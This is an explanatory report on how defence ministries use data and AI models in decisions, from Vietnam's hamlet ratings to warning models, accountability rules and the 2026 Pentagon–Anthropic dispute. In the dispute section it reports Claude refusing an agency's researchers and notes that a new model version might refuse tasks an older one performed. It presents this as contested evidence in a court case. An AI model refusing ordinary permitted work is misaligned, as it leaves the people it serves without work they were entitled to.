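| Researchers, development only | 0.14 |

The advisers' and villagers' overall ratings were within one letter grade of each other in 69 per cent of the hamlets, only slightly more than the 67 per cent expected by chance. Advisers rated 31 hamlets more than a grade higher than the villagers did, and only two more than a grade lower. The villagers' ratings were not necessarily right, since people who feared both sides may have told strangers very little.

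Even the better agreement with hamlet chiefs is partly circular, because 45 per cent of the advisers named village and hamlet chiefs as a source. Only 18 of the 40 advisers knew any Vietnamese. Advisers who thought their district was less secure also tended to visit fewer of its hamlets. Of the 11 who thought security was low, seven visited fewer than 60 per cent of the hamlets, compared with three of the 14 who thought it was high.

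Pool and colleagues nevertheless called the system "basically sound" for following trends nationally and in each district. They found no sign that advisers raised their grades over their tours, and a constant bias would leave a trend intact. This defence is reasonable for the security ratings but weaker for the overall grade, half of which came from development ratings on which observers barely agreed. The study also tested only whether different people gave similar ratings, which Pool and colleagues acknowledged could not prove the ratings true.

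#### The Tet offensive

According to official figures, 67.3 per cent of South Vietnam's 17.2 million people lived in relatively secure areas in early January 1968. At the end of the month, communist forces attacked during the ceasefire for Tet, the lunar new year. In two days they struck 39 of the 44 provincial capitals and five of the six largest cities, according to HistoryNet. The Press' *Control Of 1.1m Civilians Lost* (1968) reported that the secure share had fallen to 61 per cent by April.

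The January ratings may still have been accurate, because the system graded hamlets and the attackers went mainly for towns and bases. HistoryNet counts only about 50 hamlets among the first targets, or roughly 0.4 per cent of all hamlets, so even perfect ratings might have given no warning. The mistake was to treat the national figure as evidence that the war was nearly won, as officials had repeatedly implied before Tet. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 c*, part of the Pentagon's secret history of the war, records that the offensive took the US command by surprise even though people had predicted it.

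Different ways of counting also gave very different pictures of the damage. In April, 61 per cent of the people were in relatively secure areas, but only 36 per cent of the hamlets were (4,559 of 12,736). Robert Komer, the ambassador in charge of pacification, conceded that the population figures understated how much countryside the communists held. The US mission said the programme was back on track, but the CIA was more pessimistic. In March, its *Pacification in the Wake of the Tet Offensive in South Vietnam* (1968) described a severe setback in most provinces. In another report, the CIA expected that people in previously secure areas would take many months to regain their confidence, which no indicator measured directly.

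#### What historians dispute

Feichtinger's *Computing Counterinsurgency* (2022) describes the system as already highly controversial at the time. According to Richard Hunt's *New Directions*, Nixon's White House found the system's results vague and knew that claims based on them met with scepticism.

Critics mostly object to how officials combined the data. Mushen and Schroden argue that the single number removed local detail and distorted the picture. In a study for the research organisation RAND, summarised in Small Wars Journal's *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012), Ben Connable criticises overreliance on aggregated figures in such wars generally. Thomas Thayer, who ran the Pentagon's analysis of the war, accepted that the data were poor but defended systematic measurement.

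Later research gives Thayer some support. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* used the ratings to study killings of civilians and found that the killings varied with how much territory each side controlled, as theories of civil war predict. That pattern would be hard to explain if the ratings were mostly noise, so the security grades probably contained real information, much of which was lost when officials averaged them with development grades and reported one national figure.

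### Proxy measures

Like the Soviet power score, many HES indicators were proxies. The number of attacks on a hamlet, for example, stood in for government control. But a hamlet could go without attacks either because its people supported the government or because the Viet Cong already ran it and had no reason to attack.

An analyst can often test a proxy by asking what else would produce the same number, then looking for evidence that favours one explanation over the others. Here, useful evidence would include whether the hamlet chief dares to sleep at home and whether villagers warn soldiers about mines.

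The US command's other main proxy was the number of enemy dead. The historian Edwin Moise explains that American strategy aimed to inflict more losses than the communists could bear, so estimates of enemy strength became crucial to judging success. Mushen and Schroden describe units that inflated their counts to please headquarters and others that included dead civilians.

Even accurate casualty counts would have left out the political context that mattered most in Vietnam. Two weeks after the Tet attacks, US Ambassador Bunker told the president that the enemy had suffered a heavy military setback. His *Telegram From the Embassy in Vietnam to the Department of State* (1968) put the dead at nearly 33,000 and the force committed at about 60,000. If both figures were right, the communists had lost more than half of that force, yet they fought on for seven more years and won. The count could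 not show how many deaths North Vietnam's leaders would accept, or how American voters would react to such a large offensive after being told that the end was in sight.

### When people react to the policy

A later version of HES provides unusually good evidence about reactions. Dell and Querubin report in *Nation building through foreign intervention* that it combined answers to 169 questions into a security score from 1 (very insecure) to 5 (very secure), and that the United States used the scores to help decide where to bomb.

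The computer rounded the scores, so a hamlet scoring 1.49 became a 1 and a nearly identical hamlet scoring 1.51 became a 2. Dell and Querubin compared hamlets on either side of such thresholds to separate the effect of bombing from the conditions that had prompted it. They found that bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity and weakened local government. Bombing an insecure hamlet could therefore keep its score low and lead to more bombing.

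This finding supports the claim that reactions can defeat a policy. But it is a poor argument for relying on intuition over data, because Dell and Querubin found the effect through statistical analysis of the programme's own records. People had argued throughout the war about whether bombing created more enemies than it killed. The records could have helped answer that question much earlier if somebody had used them to study the bombing's effects as well as to choose the next targets.

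### Will to fight in Afghanistan and Ukraine

In July 2021, President Biden compared 300,000 well-equipped Afghan troops with about 75,000 Taliban fighters. Kabul fell on 15 August. The 300,000 included police and an unknown number of "ghost" soldiers, who existed only on payrolls. Many of the real soldiers surrendered, often after local deals. If only one in six of the 300,000 was present and willing to fight, the government had 50,000 fighters, which was fewer than the Taliban had, rather than four times as many.

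Human analysts made this error even though they had access to secret reports and 20 years of contact with the Afghan army. They had become more pessimistic over the summer, but in the second week of August US officials still expected Kabul to hold for one to three months.

The Afghan army's will to fight also depended on American policy. The US inspector general for Afghanistan concluded in 2022 that the decision to withdraw American troops and contractors was the single most important cause of the army's collapse. Soldiers who had fought for years with American air support and maintenance had much less reason to fight without them. Even an accurate estimate of their morale from 2019 would have been out of date by 2021.

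Six months later, US intelligence made the opposite mistake about Ukraine. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators in March 2022 that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight and that this had been a bad assessment. Always discounting troop numbers would have helped analysts in Kabul but made their error about Kyiv worse.

### Expert judgement against simple rules

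In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with simple statistical rules, for example about which prisoners would break parole. In nearly all of them, the rules did at least as well as the experts. In 2000 Grove and colleagues extended the comparison to 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology. The rules were about 10 per cent more accurate on average, and the experts were clearly more accurate in only eight. A rule gives the same fact the same weight every time, but tired or distracted people do not.

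Patients and parolees are numerous, however, and rarely try to deceive the forecaster. Philip Tetlock's study of political experts is closer to a ministry's work. From the 1980s to 2003 he collected forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics for a living. On average they did little better than guessing and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. They were hardly more accurate within their specialities than outside them. Those who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one theory, but were still less accurate than the best statistical models.

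Language models further weaken the case for specialists. A model can process a province's history and newspapers in several languages within minutes, whereas most of the Vietnam advisers in the 1967 study could not speak to villagers without an interpreter. However, models cannot use information that nobody has written down, and tests have found that their advice can vary by country and region in ways that are hard to justify.

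#### What remains of the three claims

An area specialist should overrule a model when they know something specific that it does not, but a general feel for the region is not enough. Meehl himself gave the standard exception. If a rule predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. Grove and Meehl thought that the few cases in which experts beat the rules were probably due partly to chance and partly to information that the rules lacked.

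Many facts that seem to be missing are publicly available. Newspapers reported a wave of Afghan army surrenders in May 2021, three months before Kabul fell. A troop count left out the surrenders, but a language model searching the press could have found them.

The claim about reactions is a weaker argument for human forecasts. It is a good reason to distrust a model when a government is about to do something new, because past data may contain no similar case. But nothing in Tetlock's record of expert forecasts suggests that experts foresee such reactions well, and AI systems have also struggled to predict what would happen if a government acted. The sensible response is to treat both forecasts as uncertain, look for places where a similar policy was and was not tried, and prefer steps that the government can reverse.

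This evidence doesn't weaken the claim about values and authority. Researchers can score a forecast against what happened, but they can't use an outcome to show whether a government was right to risk 200 soldiers to rescue 50 civilians. Averaging schools with security in HES involved this kind of value judgement, as does deciding how much weight to give each possible war in a budget.

Officials can stretch this claim too far, though. "The public would never accept conscription" is a forecast that polls can partly test, even though it sounds like a statement about values. Having the authority to accept a risk does not give a minister special knowledge of how large it is.

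### Structured overrides

The best evidence on when people should adjust a model's forecast comes from business. In 2009 Fildes and colleagues examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts at four companies whose staff could change the software's figures. Large changes tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones, which suggests that staff were too optimistic. Staff probably based most of the large changes on new information but made many of the small ones without any. War differs from sales, but a defence ministry could reasonably require staff to base any override of a model's forecast on new information.

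1. **Write first.** Area specialists record their own estimate and reasons before they see the model's figure.
2. **Name the missing fact.** Anyone who wants to change the figure states what the model lacks, how they know it and how far it should move the estimate. They also check that the model does not already use the fact, because counting it twice would exaggerate its effect.
3. **Argue the adversary's case.** A second team, with the same information, explains what it would do in the adversary's place and how it would exploit the ministry's reasoning.
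4. **Keep the score.** Officials record the model's figure, the override and the final estimate, then compare all three with what happens.

Each step takes time, so if an attack could come within hours, the ministry may have to skip the second team and act on the model's figure and one specialist's note.

### A warning before an election and a religious holiday

Suppose the warning model from the earlier examples raises an alarm about a neighbouring country in April, implying an 8.3 per cent chance of attack that month. A religious holiday begins in both countries on 17 April, and the neighbour holds an election on the 20th. The model uses lorry movements, fuel purchases and radio traffic, but has no information about either date.

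Two specialists write down their estimates first. One says 2 per cent, because the neighbour's army always delivers ballot boxes and guards polling stations. The other says 15 per cent, because the army has cancelled the holiday leave that normally sends half its soldiers home.

Analysts can easily check the first specialist's fact by running the model on 120 past election months in similar countries, none of which ended in an attack. The model raises an alarm in 24 of them, a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent instead of the usual 5. At that rate, the estimated chance of attack after an alarm falls to 2.2 per cent.

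The cancelled leave could push the estimate back up. If armies are three times as likely to cancel leave before an attack as before an ordinary election, the chance of an attack rises to 6.4 per cent. That would justify the 20 million deployment in the earlier example, which is worth making above 5 per cent. But the figure of three is a guess, and if it were below about 2.3, the chance would stay under 5 per cent. A researcher searches the neighbour's newspapers and finds that the holiday and an election last coincided 11 years ago. The army cancelled leave then too, so that soldiers could guard polling stations, and no attack followed. A single case proves little, but it gives an ordinary explanation, and the officials decide not to count the cancelled leave as evidence of an attack.

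The second team then argues that this would be a good week to attack, because the ministry has just found an innocent reason to ignore the lorries and many of its air-defence crews will be at home. Attacks have come during holidays before. Most senior American and South Vietnamese leaders were away for the holiday when the main Tet attacks began, according to HistoryNet, and Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur in 1973. If the adversary is twice as likely to attack in such a month as in any other, the chance of an attack that month is 4.3 per cent.

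| What the ministry takes into account | Chance of attack |
|---|---|
| The alarm alone | 8.3% |
| The alarm and the election | 2.2% |
| The alarm, the election and cancelled leave as a sign of attack | 6.4% |
| The alarm, the election and an adversary who favours such months | 4.3% |

The officials therefore tell the minister that the chance is probably between 2 and 4 per cent, and that it would be higher if the cancelled leave turned out to be significant. This is too low to justify the 20 million deployment, which might also alarm the neighbour during its campaign. A smaller precaution is to keep air-defence crews on call at their own bases over the holiday. If that costs 4 million and would avert 200 million of losses, it is worth doing when the chance is above 2 per cent. The neighbour is also unlikely to notice it.

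The minister still has to decide whether to cancel the holiday for several hundred crew members over a danger that will probably not appear. If the minister also warns the public, voters in the neighbouring country may see this as interference in their election. The specialists can estimate how those voters would react, but only someone with political authority can decide whether to accept the consequences.

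If April passes quietly, that is only weak evidence that the override was right, because the model's estimate of an attack was also low. A common scoring method squares the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for an attack, 0 for none), so lower scores are better. Cutting the estimate from 8.3 to 4.3 per cent improves the score by about 0.005 if there is no attack and worsens it by about 0.075 if there is one. One missed attack would therefore cancel the gains from about 15 correct cuts of this size, and the ministry would need years of overrides from all its regional desks to judge the practice fairly.

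Officials can check the facts behind a specialist's override without waiting to see whether an attack comes. By early May, they should know whether the lorries carried ballot boxes and whether the soldiers went on leave after the vote. If a specialist's facts are often wrong, the ministry can give their next override less weight.

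## Assigning responsibility, testing systems and keeping records

In the April example, a warning model raised an alarm, officials lowered its estimate, and the minister chose a small precaution instead of a full deployment. If the neighbour then attacked, the officials and the minister could each blame someone else. A ministry can prevent much of this by deciding in advance what each person will have to explain and put right if something goes wrong.

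| Who | Answers for | In the April example |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Using the software properly and reporting its limits | Saying that about eleven in twelve alarms are false |
| System owner | The data, the model version, its tests and its alert settings | Keeping the lorry counts up to date |
| Commander or senior official | The recommendation, including any override | Cutting the estimate from 8.3 per cent to between 2 and 4 |
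| Minister | The risk the country accepts | Declining the 20 million deployment |
| Legislature | The law, the money and the questions it asks | Paying for testers and demanding their results |

The system owner, the official who runs and maintains the software, is the easiest to overlook when assigning responsibility. In the earlier case of the 40 lorries, the analyst on duty did nothing unusual, and someone else had set the alert threshold at 35. Disciplining the analyst would leave that threshold in place.

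Armed forces traditionally hold commanders responsible for everything their units do. This gives them good reason to ask questions, but they can't inspect a database that another agency maintains. After the Minab school strike, Palantir denied responsibility for the data its software used, and the Pentagon has not said publicly who should have corrected the outdated entry.

### What the rules cover

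The most detailed rules on military AI concern weapons. Many of these rules do not cover models that rank budget items or estimate the chance of an invasion, even though such a model may affect more lives than any single weapon.

| Rule | Does it cover budget models and threat assessments? | Force |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | No, only weapon systems | Binding inside the Pentagon |
| Pentagon AI strategy, January 2026 | Yes, through contracts | Binding inside the Pentagon |
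| US defence authorisation acts | Partly | Law |
| Britain's JSP 936 | Yes | Binding inside the ministry |
| NATO's principles of responsible use | Yes | Political commitment |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Yes | Political commitment |
| EU AI Act | No, if the use is exclusively military | Law |

Under the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, people must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them. This review would normally cover a drone that selects its own targets, but not a model whose analysis led the Pentagon to buy 5,000 such drones. Congress requires the Pentagon to report any change to the directive within 30 days. A revision would require review of such models only if it extended the directive beyond weapons.

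Congress has begun to deal with other kinds of AI in its annual defence authorisation acts. In the act for fiscal 2025, it declared that AI must not weaken human control over the president's nuclear decisions. In the act for fiscal 2026, it told the Pentagon to form a team to oversee AI models and to write a common method for assessing them by June 2027. Officials could use such a method to find unreliable models, but not to identify who had used those models in their work.

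In the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The clause limits what a supplier may forbid, but it does not make advice more reliable. "Lawful" is also a low standard for advice, since no law stops a minister from acting on a badly calibrated forecast.

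In 2021, NATO's members agreed on six principles for using AI, including accountability and traceability. The 2023 Political Declaration, a US initiative that more than 50 governments have endorsed, is more specific. It explicitly covers decision-support systems, even those for finance and payroll, and commits governments to methods and documents that their own staff can audit. Neither agreement provides for inspectors or penalties.

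The EU AI Act excludes systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A company that sells the same model to a defence ministry and to hospitals still has duties under the Act for the hospitals' use, but not for the ministry's.

### Britain's rules and its paperwork

Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936 is the most useful of these rules for decision support. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* applies to software in information systems across the ministry as well as in equipment, so it covers AI budgeting models. It counts the data and operating procedures as part of the software. According to the cover note to the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1*, the ministry wants to assure Parliament and the public that it is adopting AI safely. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork*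 (2025) describes the ministry's five ethical principles, outside advisory panel and senior officers for responsible AI.

These safeguards seem to apply much less to ordinary paperwork. In November 2026, a freedom-of-information request revealed that the UK Ministry of Defence does not centrally track AI use in policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify its output, according to *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026).

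Leaving the check to the author is reasonable for a routine note, because the author usually knows the subject. But a register of which papers used each tool helps when someone discovers a fault later. Suppose the ministry learns in June that a tool has been mixing up two countries' troop numbers since March. Staff could use the register to find the 30 papers that relied on the tool and recheck them in a day, at 15 minutes each. Without it, they would have to reopen all 2,000 papers from those months, which would take 500 hours.

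A register would also help the public find out where a ministry has used AI. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, in *Freedom of information (FOI) and artificial intelligence*, advises that freedom-of-information law covers information that staff generate with AI for their work. But a central government department can refuse a request if finding the answer would cost more than £600, which the rules treat as 24 hours of work. A ministry with 2,000 papers and no register could therefore lawfully refuse to say which of them involved AI.

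The ministry has disclosed one large use of AI. In October 2024, Luke Pollard, the armed forces minister, said AI was helping to analyse more than 8,000 responses to the Strategic Defence Review, totalling 2.2 million words, according to Army Technology's *UK MoD using AI to help prepare defence review outcome*. Army Technology's *AI used in UK defence review stays unnamed* reports that the government then refused to name the software, arguing that naming it would probably harm strategy development and operational capability.

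Even if that secrecy was justified, the ministry could have checked the results and published how often the software misread or left out an argument, without naming the product. Ten people reading 200 words a minute would finish 2.2 million words in about 18 hours each.

Guidance from the New Zealand Ministry of Defence is stricter, requiring a deputy secretary's approval before staff use AI-generated information in their work. Each use then has a named senior approver, which may suit a small ministry with few users. But 100 requests a day at five minutes each would take more than eight hours, and a deputy secretary with other work would soon start approving them unread. A large ministry would do better to let staff draft with AI without prior approval and require a register entry whenever AI output supports advice to a minister.

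### When AI drafts reports to Congress

Congress oversees the Pentagon partly through the hundreds of reports it requires the department to write. In June 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said an employee could load the papers for an annual report into GenAI.mil and have it write the draft. He said the job would take five hours instead of 200, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*. He gave this as an example of what users had discovered they could do. The figures are not a measured saving, because he did not name a report or describe any comparison between the old and new versions.

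They also leave little time for checking. If a report makes 300 factual claims and each takes four minutes to check against its source, checking them all would take 20 hours. A machine draft with a full human check would then take about 25 hours, still far less than 200 hours.

Officials also learned about their subject during some of the 200 hours. An official who spends weeks on a report about spare parts will telephone depots, notice that two figures disagree and be able to answer questions at a hearing. If the same official edits a draft instead, they may know only what it contains. But the Pentagon delivers many reports late, and a decent report before the budget vote is more useful to Congress than an excellent one after it.

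Committees could protect themselves with little effort by requiring a source for every figure and the name of an official who vouches for it. Their staff could then check a random sample. If 5 per cent of the claims are wrong, checking 20 gives a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one error. Checking 60 raises that to 95 per cent and would take four hours.

It would be more worrying if committee staff used AI to summarise AI-drafted reports, because a wrong number could then pass from a Pentagon database into a spending vote without anyone checking it.

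### The office that tests the systems

Software needs independent testing even when people check each document it helps produce. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, partly because it did not trust the armed services to judge weapons they wanted to buy. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46. He argued that it duplicated other work and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year.

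A smaller central testing office means fewer testers whose careers do not depend on the service that wants the system. The number of tests may not fall, because the services also run their own.

The Pentagon has, however, promised stronger testing and clearer accountability for Maven. If Maven changed significantly every month, and a realistic test of each version took five people three weeks, testing would take 180 person-weeks a year. That is about four full-time staff, or nearly a tenth of the reduced office, for one system. The testers could save time by running a fixed set of past cases on every version and doing the full test only for major changes.

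Nobody outside the Pentagon can yet tell whether the promise or the staff cut will matter more. Published error rates for Maven would be the best sign that the promise was real.

### Dependence on a supplier

A ministry that uses a company's language model also depends on the company's terms. In 2026, this led to a legal fight between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security work, since March 2025. That autumn the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions. Anthropic removed most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated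 what AI could do in mass surveillance.

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company. A few days later, Hegseth formally labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

#### The two sides

The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can remove a president who misuses a lawful weapon but cannot remove a company's executives. Michael also warned that a hostile supplier might alter or disable a model during a war. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of software that the forces depend on (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

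Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. It argued that a company may refuse to supply a product for a job the product cannot do safely, and it offered to help the department move to another supplier. That answers much of the argument about democracy, because the government could still do anything the law allowed with someone else's software. But this answer is weaker if no other model is as good, or if every supplier sets the same limits.

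#### Two courts, two results

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but found no legal basis for the wider ban. According to evidence that the government did not rebut, Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

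On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other law by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but considered them irrelevant. The judges held that, under this law, the Pentagon needed only a reasonable fear that Claude might fail to do what the department required. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

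The majority relied partly on two incidents. Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had reportedly said that a possible military operation would break its terms. Judge Lin's order describes what seem to be the same incidents differently. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which produced the refusals, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that he did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

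The technical disagreement is narrower than it sounds. Anthropic can't change a model the Pentagon has already installed, but it trains limits into its models, and a new version might refuse a task the old one performed. The Pentagon tests each version before approving it, which should catch frequent refusals, but even hundreds of test runs can miss rare refusals or rare dangerous advice.

#### The latest position

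On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings favouring the government in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in November.

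The Pentagon has been replacing Claude. Officials expected to move all classified AI work to other models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that the department did not use Claude for "war activities", according to the partisan website Freedom Bunker (*“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

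The Pentagon has changed supplier but still faces limits set by suppliers. OpenAI says its defence contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions" (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It is unclear how these limits fit with the "any lawful use" clause. The wording of the contracts may reconcile them, or the Pentagon may have accepted roughly the same limits from OpenAI that it refused from another company.

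The switch also makes past advice harder to audit. If Claude drafted an assessment in August and the Pentagon removed the model in October, an auditor can no longer ask it the same question. Anthropic could not reconstruct the exchange either, because it never saw the prompts. A ministry should therefore save the prompts and answers behind important advice, and buy the right to keep a retired model for audits.

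### Legitimacy and chains of command

Erskine, in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, presents the advice of an Australian National University project that ran from 2022 to 2025 with funding from Australia's defence department. The researchers expect four complications when governments use AI in decisions to go to war. Two are automation bias and a loss of human judgement that could lead to unintended escalation, and the other two concern legitimacy and the chain of command.

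Using an algorithm may undermine the legitimacy of a decision if nobody can explain how it reached its conclusion. Suppose a government asks parliament to approve a strike because a model estimates a 60 per cent chance of an enemy attack. If members cannot learn the reasons for the estimate, they must take it on trust, and so must allies. However, ministers asked for similar trust on the basis of secret intelligence long before AI. A model with 200 forecasts scored against what happened may even be easier to defend than a general's instinct, provided the government lets a parliamentary committee see the scores.

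The researchers think AI could either improve or damage chains of command. A defence secretary who can see one battalion's fuel levels may start to bypass several commanders and give that battalion orders directly. Power can also move downwards unintentionally, because a junior engineer who adjusts an alert setting helps decide which crises reach the minister.

Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams, two of the project's researchers, recommend that ministries write down the roles of the software and the people before using a system, and decide which changes should trigger a new risk assessment. Ashley Deeks, a law professor, recommends contracts that let the ministry examine a supplier's data and training, and calls for openness about reviews after errors. She also argues that a state which wrongly uses force because of an AI error has probably broken international law, unless the mistake was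 honest and objectively reasonable. Without records, a government would struggle to show that its mistake met that standard.

The researchers developed this expert advice in two workshops and discussed it with Australian officials. They did not test whether ministries that follow it make better decisions.

### Fewer approvals or stronger checks

There is a serious case for speed. A UK parliamentary committee urged the Ministry of Defence to become more comfortable taking risks and developing technology quickly, and complained that complex procurement and slow security clearance keep smaller companies out. Software that takes two years to approve may be obsolete when it arrives, and staff who have no approved tool may paste sensitive papers into an unapproved one. In his January strategy, Hegseth went further and argued that moving too slowly is a greater risk than using imperfectly aligned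 AI, which does not always do what its users intend.

*The Business of Military AI* (Ayoub, 2026) warns that military AI could endanger lives and civil liberties without oversight and safeguards. Shared software makes mistakes more serious because a faulty update can mislead every headquarters on the same day, whereas a careless analyst misleads only one office.

Much of this disagreement disappears if a ministry distinguishes approvals from checks. Suppose five officials must approve a tool in turn, and each takes four working days and notices 20 per cent of the serious faults. If they notice faults independently, together they will catch 67 per cent. But if all five read the same two-page summary, they may all notice the same 20 per cent, and the last four approvals will add 16 days without catching any more faults. One tester who spent ten days using the tool and caught 60 per cent of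 the faults would then take half as long as the five officials and catch three times as many.

A ministry should therefore cut approvals that add no new information and use some of the saved time for testing. By that standard, the Pentagon was right to look for approvals to remove but probably wrong to halve its test office.

### A decision record

A decision record is a short note in which people write down what they know and why they chose as they did, before they learn the outcome. Memory is a poor substitute for a written record. In 1975 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth reported a study in which students predicted the results of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, and were later asked to recall their predictions. When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they actually had.

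A record for the April example might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Should we deploy air-defence batteries to the border before the 17 April holiday, at a cost of 20 million? |
| Data cut-off | 9 April, 18:00. Satellite images of the northern sector end on 6 April. |
| Model version | Warning model 4.2, alert settings unchanged since 1 March |
| Stated uncertainty | Model: 8.3%. Officials: 2–4%. Deployment is worthwhile above 5%. |
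| Checks made | Ran the model on 120 past election months and searched newspapers for earlier cancelled leave. Nobody has confirmed what the lorries carry. |
| Overrides | The head of the regional desk lowered the model's figure because armies move lorries for elections. |
| Dissent | One specialist estimated 15%, citing cancelled leave. The second team argued that the holiday is a good time to attack. |
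| Decision and person responsible | On 10 April the minister declined the deployment and kept air-defence crews on call, on the advice of the director of operations. |
| Review date | 14 April, or at once if field hospitals appear near the border |

The dissent and the unfinished checks are probably the most valuable entries, because an official summary would usually leave them out. The review date also matters, because without it a decision that made sense on 10 April could stand unexamined for a week while the evidence changed.

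Staff could fill in this record within half an hour, but they should not have to do so for every use of AI. If GenAI.mil's 1.5 million users each spent ten minutes a day on records, the work would take 250,000 hours a day. A sensible rule would require a record only when AI output supports advice to a minister or informs a decision to move forces, commit more than a set sum or override a warning.

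Officials may stop writing down their doubts if they expect newspapers to publish them. The ministry can keep records secret for some years while giving auditors and a parliamentary committee immediate access. It should also lock each record on the day of the decision, so that any later change appears as a dated addition.

### Using the record after a failure

Suppose the neighbour attacks on 18 April. The attack would not prove that anyone made a mistake, because events with a 3 per cent chance happen about once in 33 times. An auditor would use the record to check whether the 3 per cent estimate was reasonable.

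1. **Repeat the analysis.** The auditor runs version 4.2 on the data available at 18:00 on 9 April. If the result is no longer 8.3 per cent, the system owner has to explain what changed.
2. **Look for information that never arrived.** The record shows a gap in the northern images. The auditor finds that another agency had images from 8 April showing new field hospitals. If field hospitals are four times as likely to appear before an attack as at other times, the second team's estimate of 4.3 per cent rises to about 15 per cent, three times the threshold for deploying. The system owner answers for the missing connection between the two agencies.
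3. **Test the override.** The officials relied on a 20 per cent false-alarm rate from only 120 election months, which has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. If the true rate was 13 per cent, the second team's estimate would have been about 6.5 per cent even without the field hospitals. The officials' range of 2 to 4 per cent was therefore too narrow, and the head of the regional desk answers for that.
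4. **Check what reached the minister.** If the director of operations left the dissent out of the minister's paper, the director answers for the omission. If the minister read it and still declined to deploy, the minister answers to parliament for accepting the risk.

Without the record, an inquiry might well have blamed the model, even though the model had produced a warning. The inquiry might also have blamed the minister for ignoring that 8.3 per cent warning, which the minister's own officials had advised against acting on.

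Auditors who review records only after disasters will miss faults that happened to do no harm. The gap between the two agencies' images probably affected other borders too, but no attack followed there, so nobody had a reason to look. If the auditor had reviewed 20 randomly chosen records in January, three months before the attack, several might have shown the same gap.
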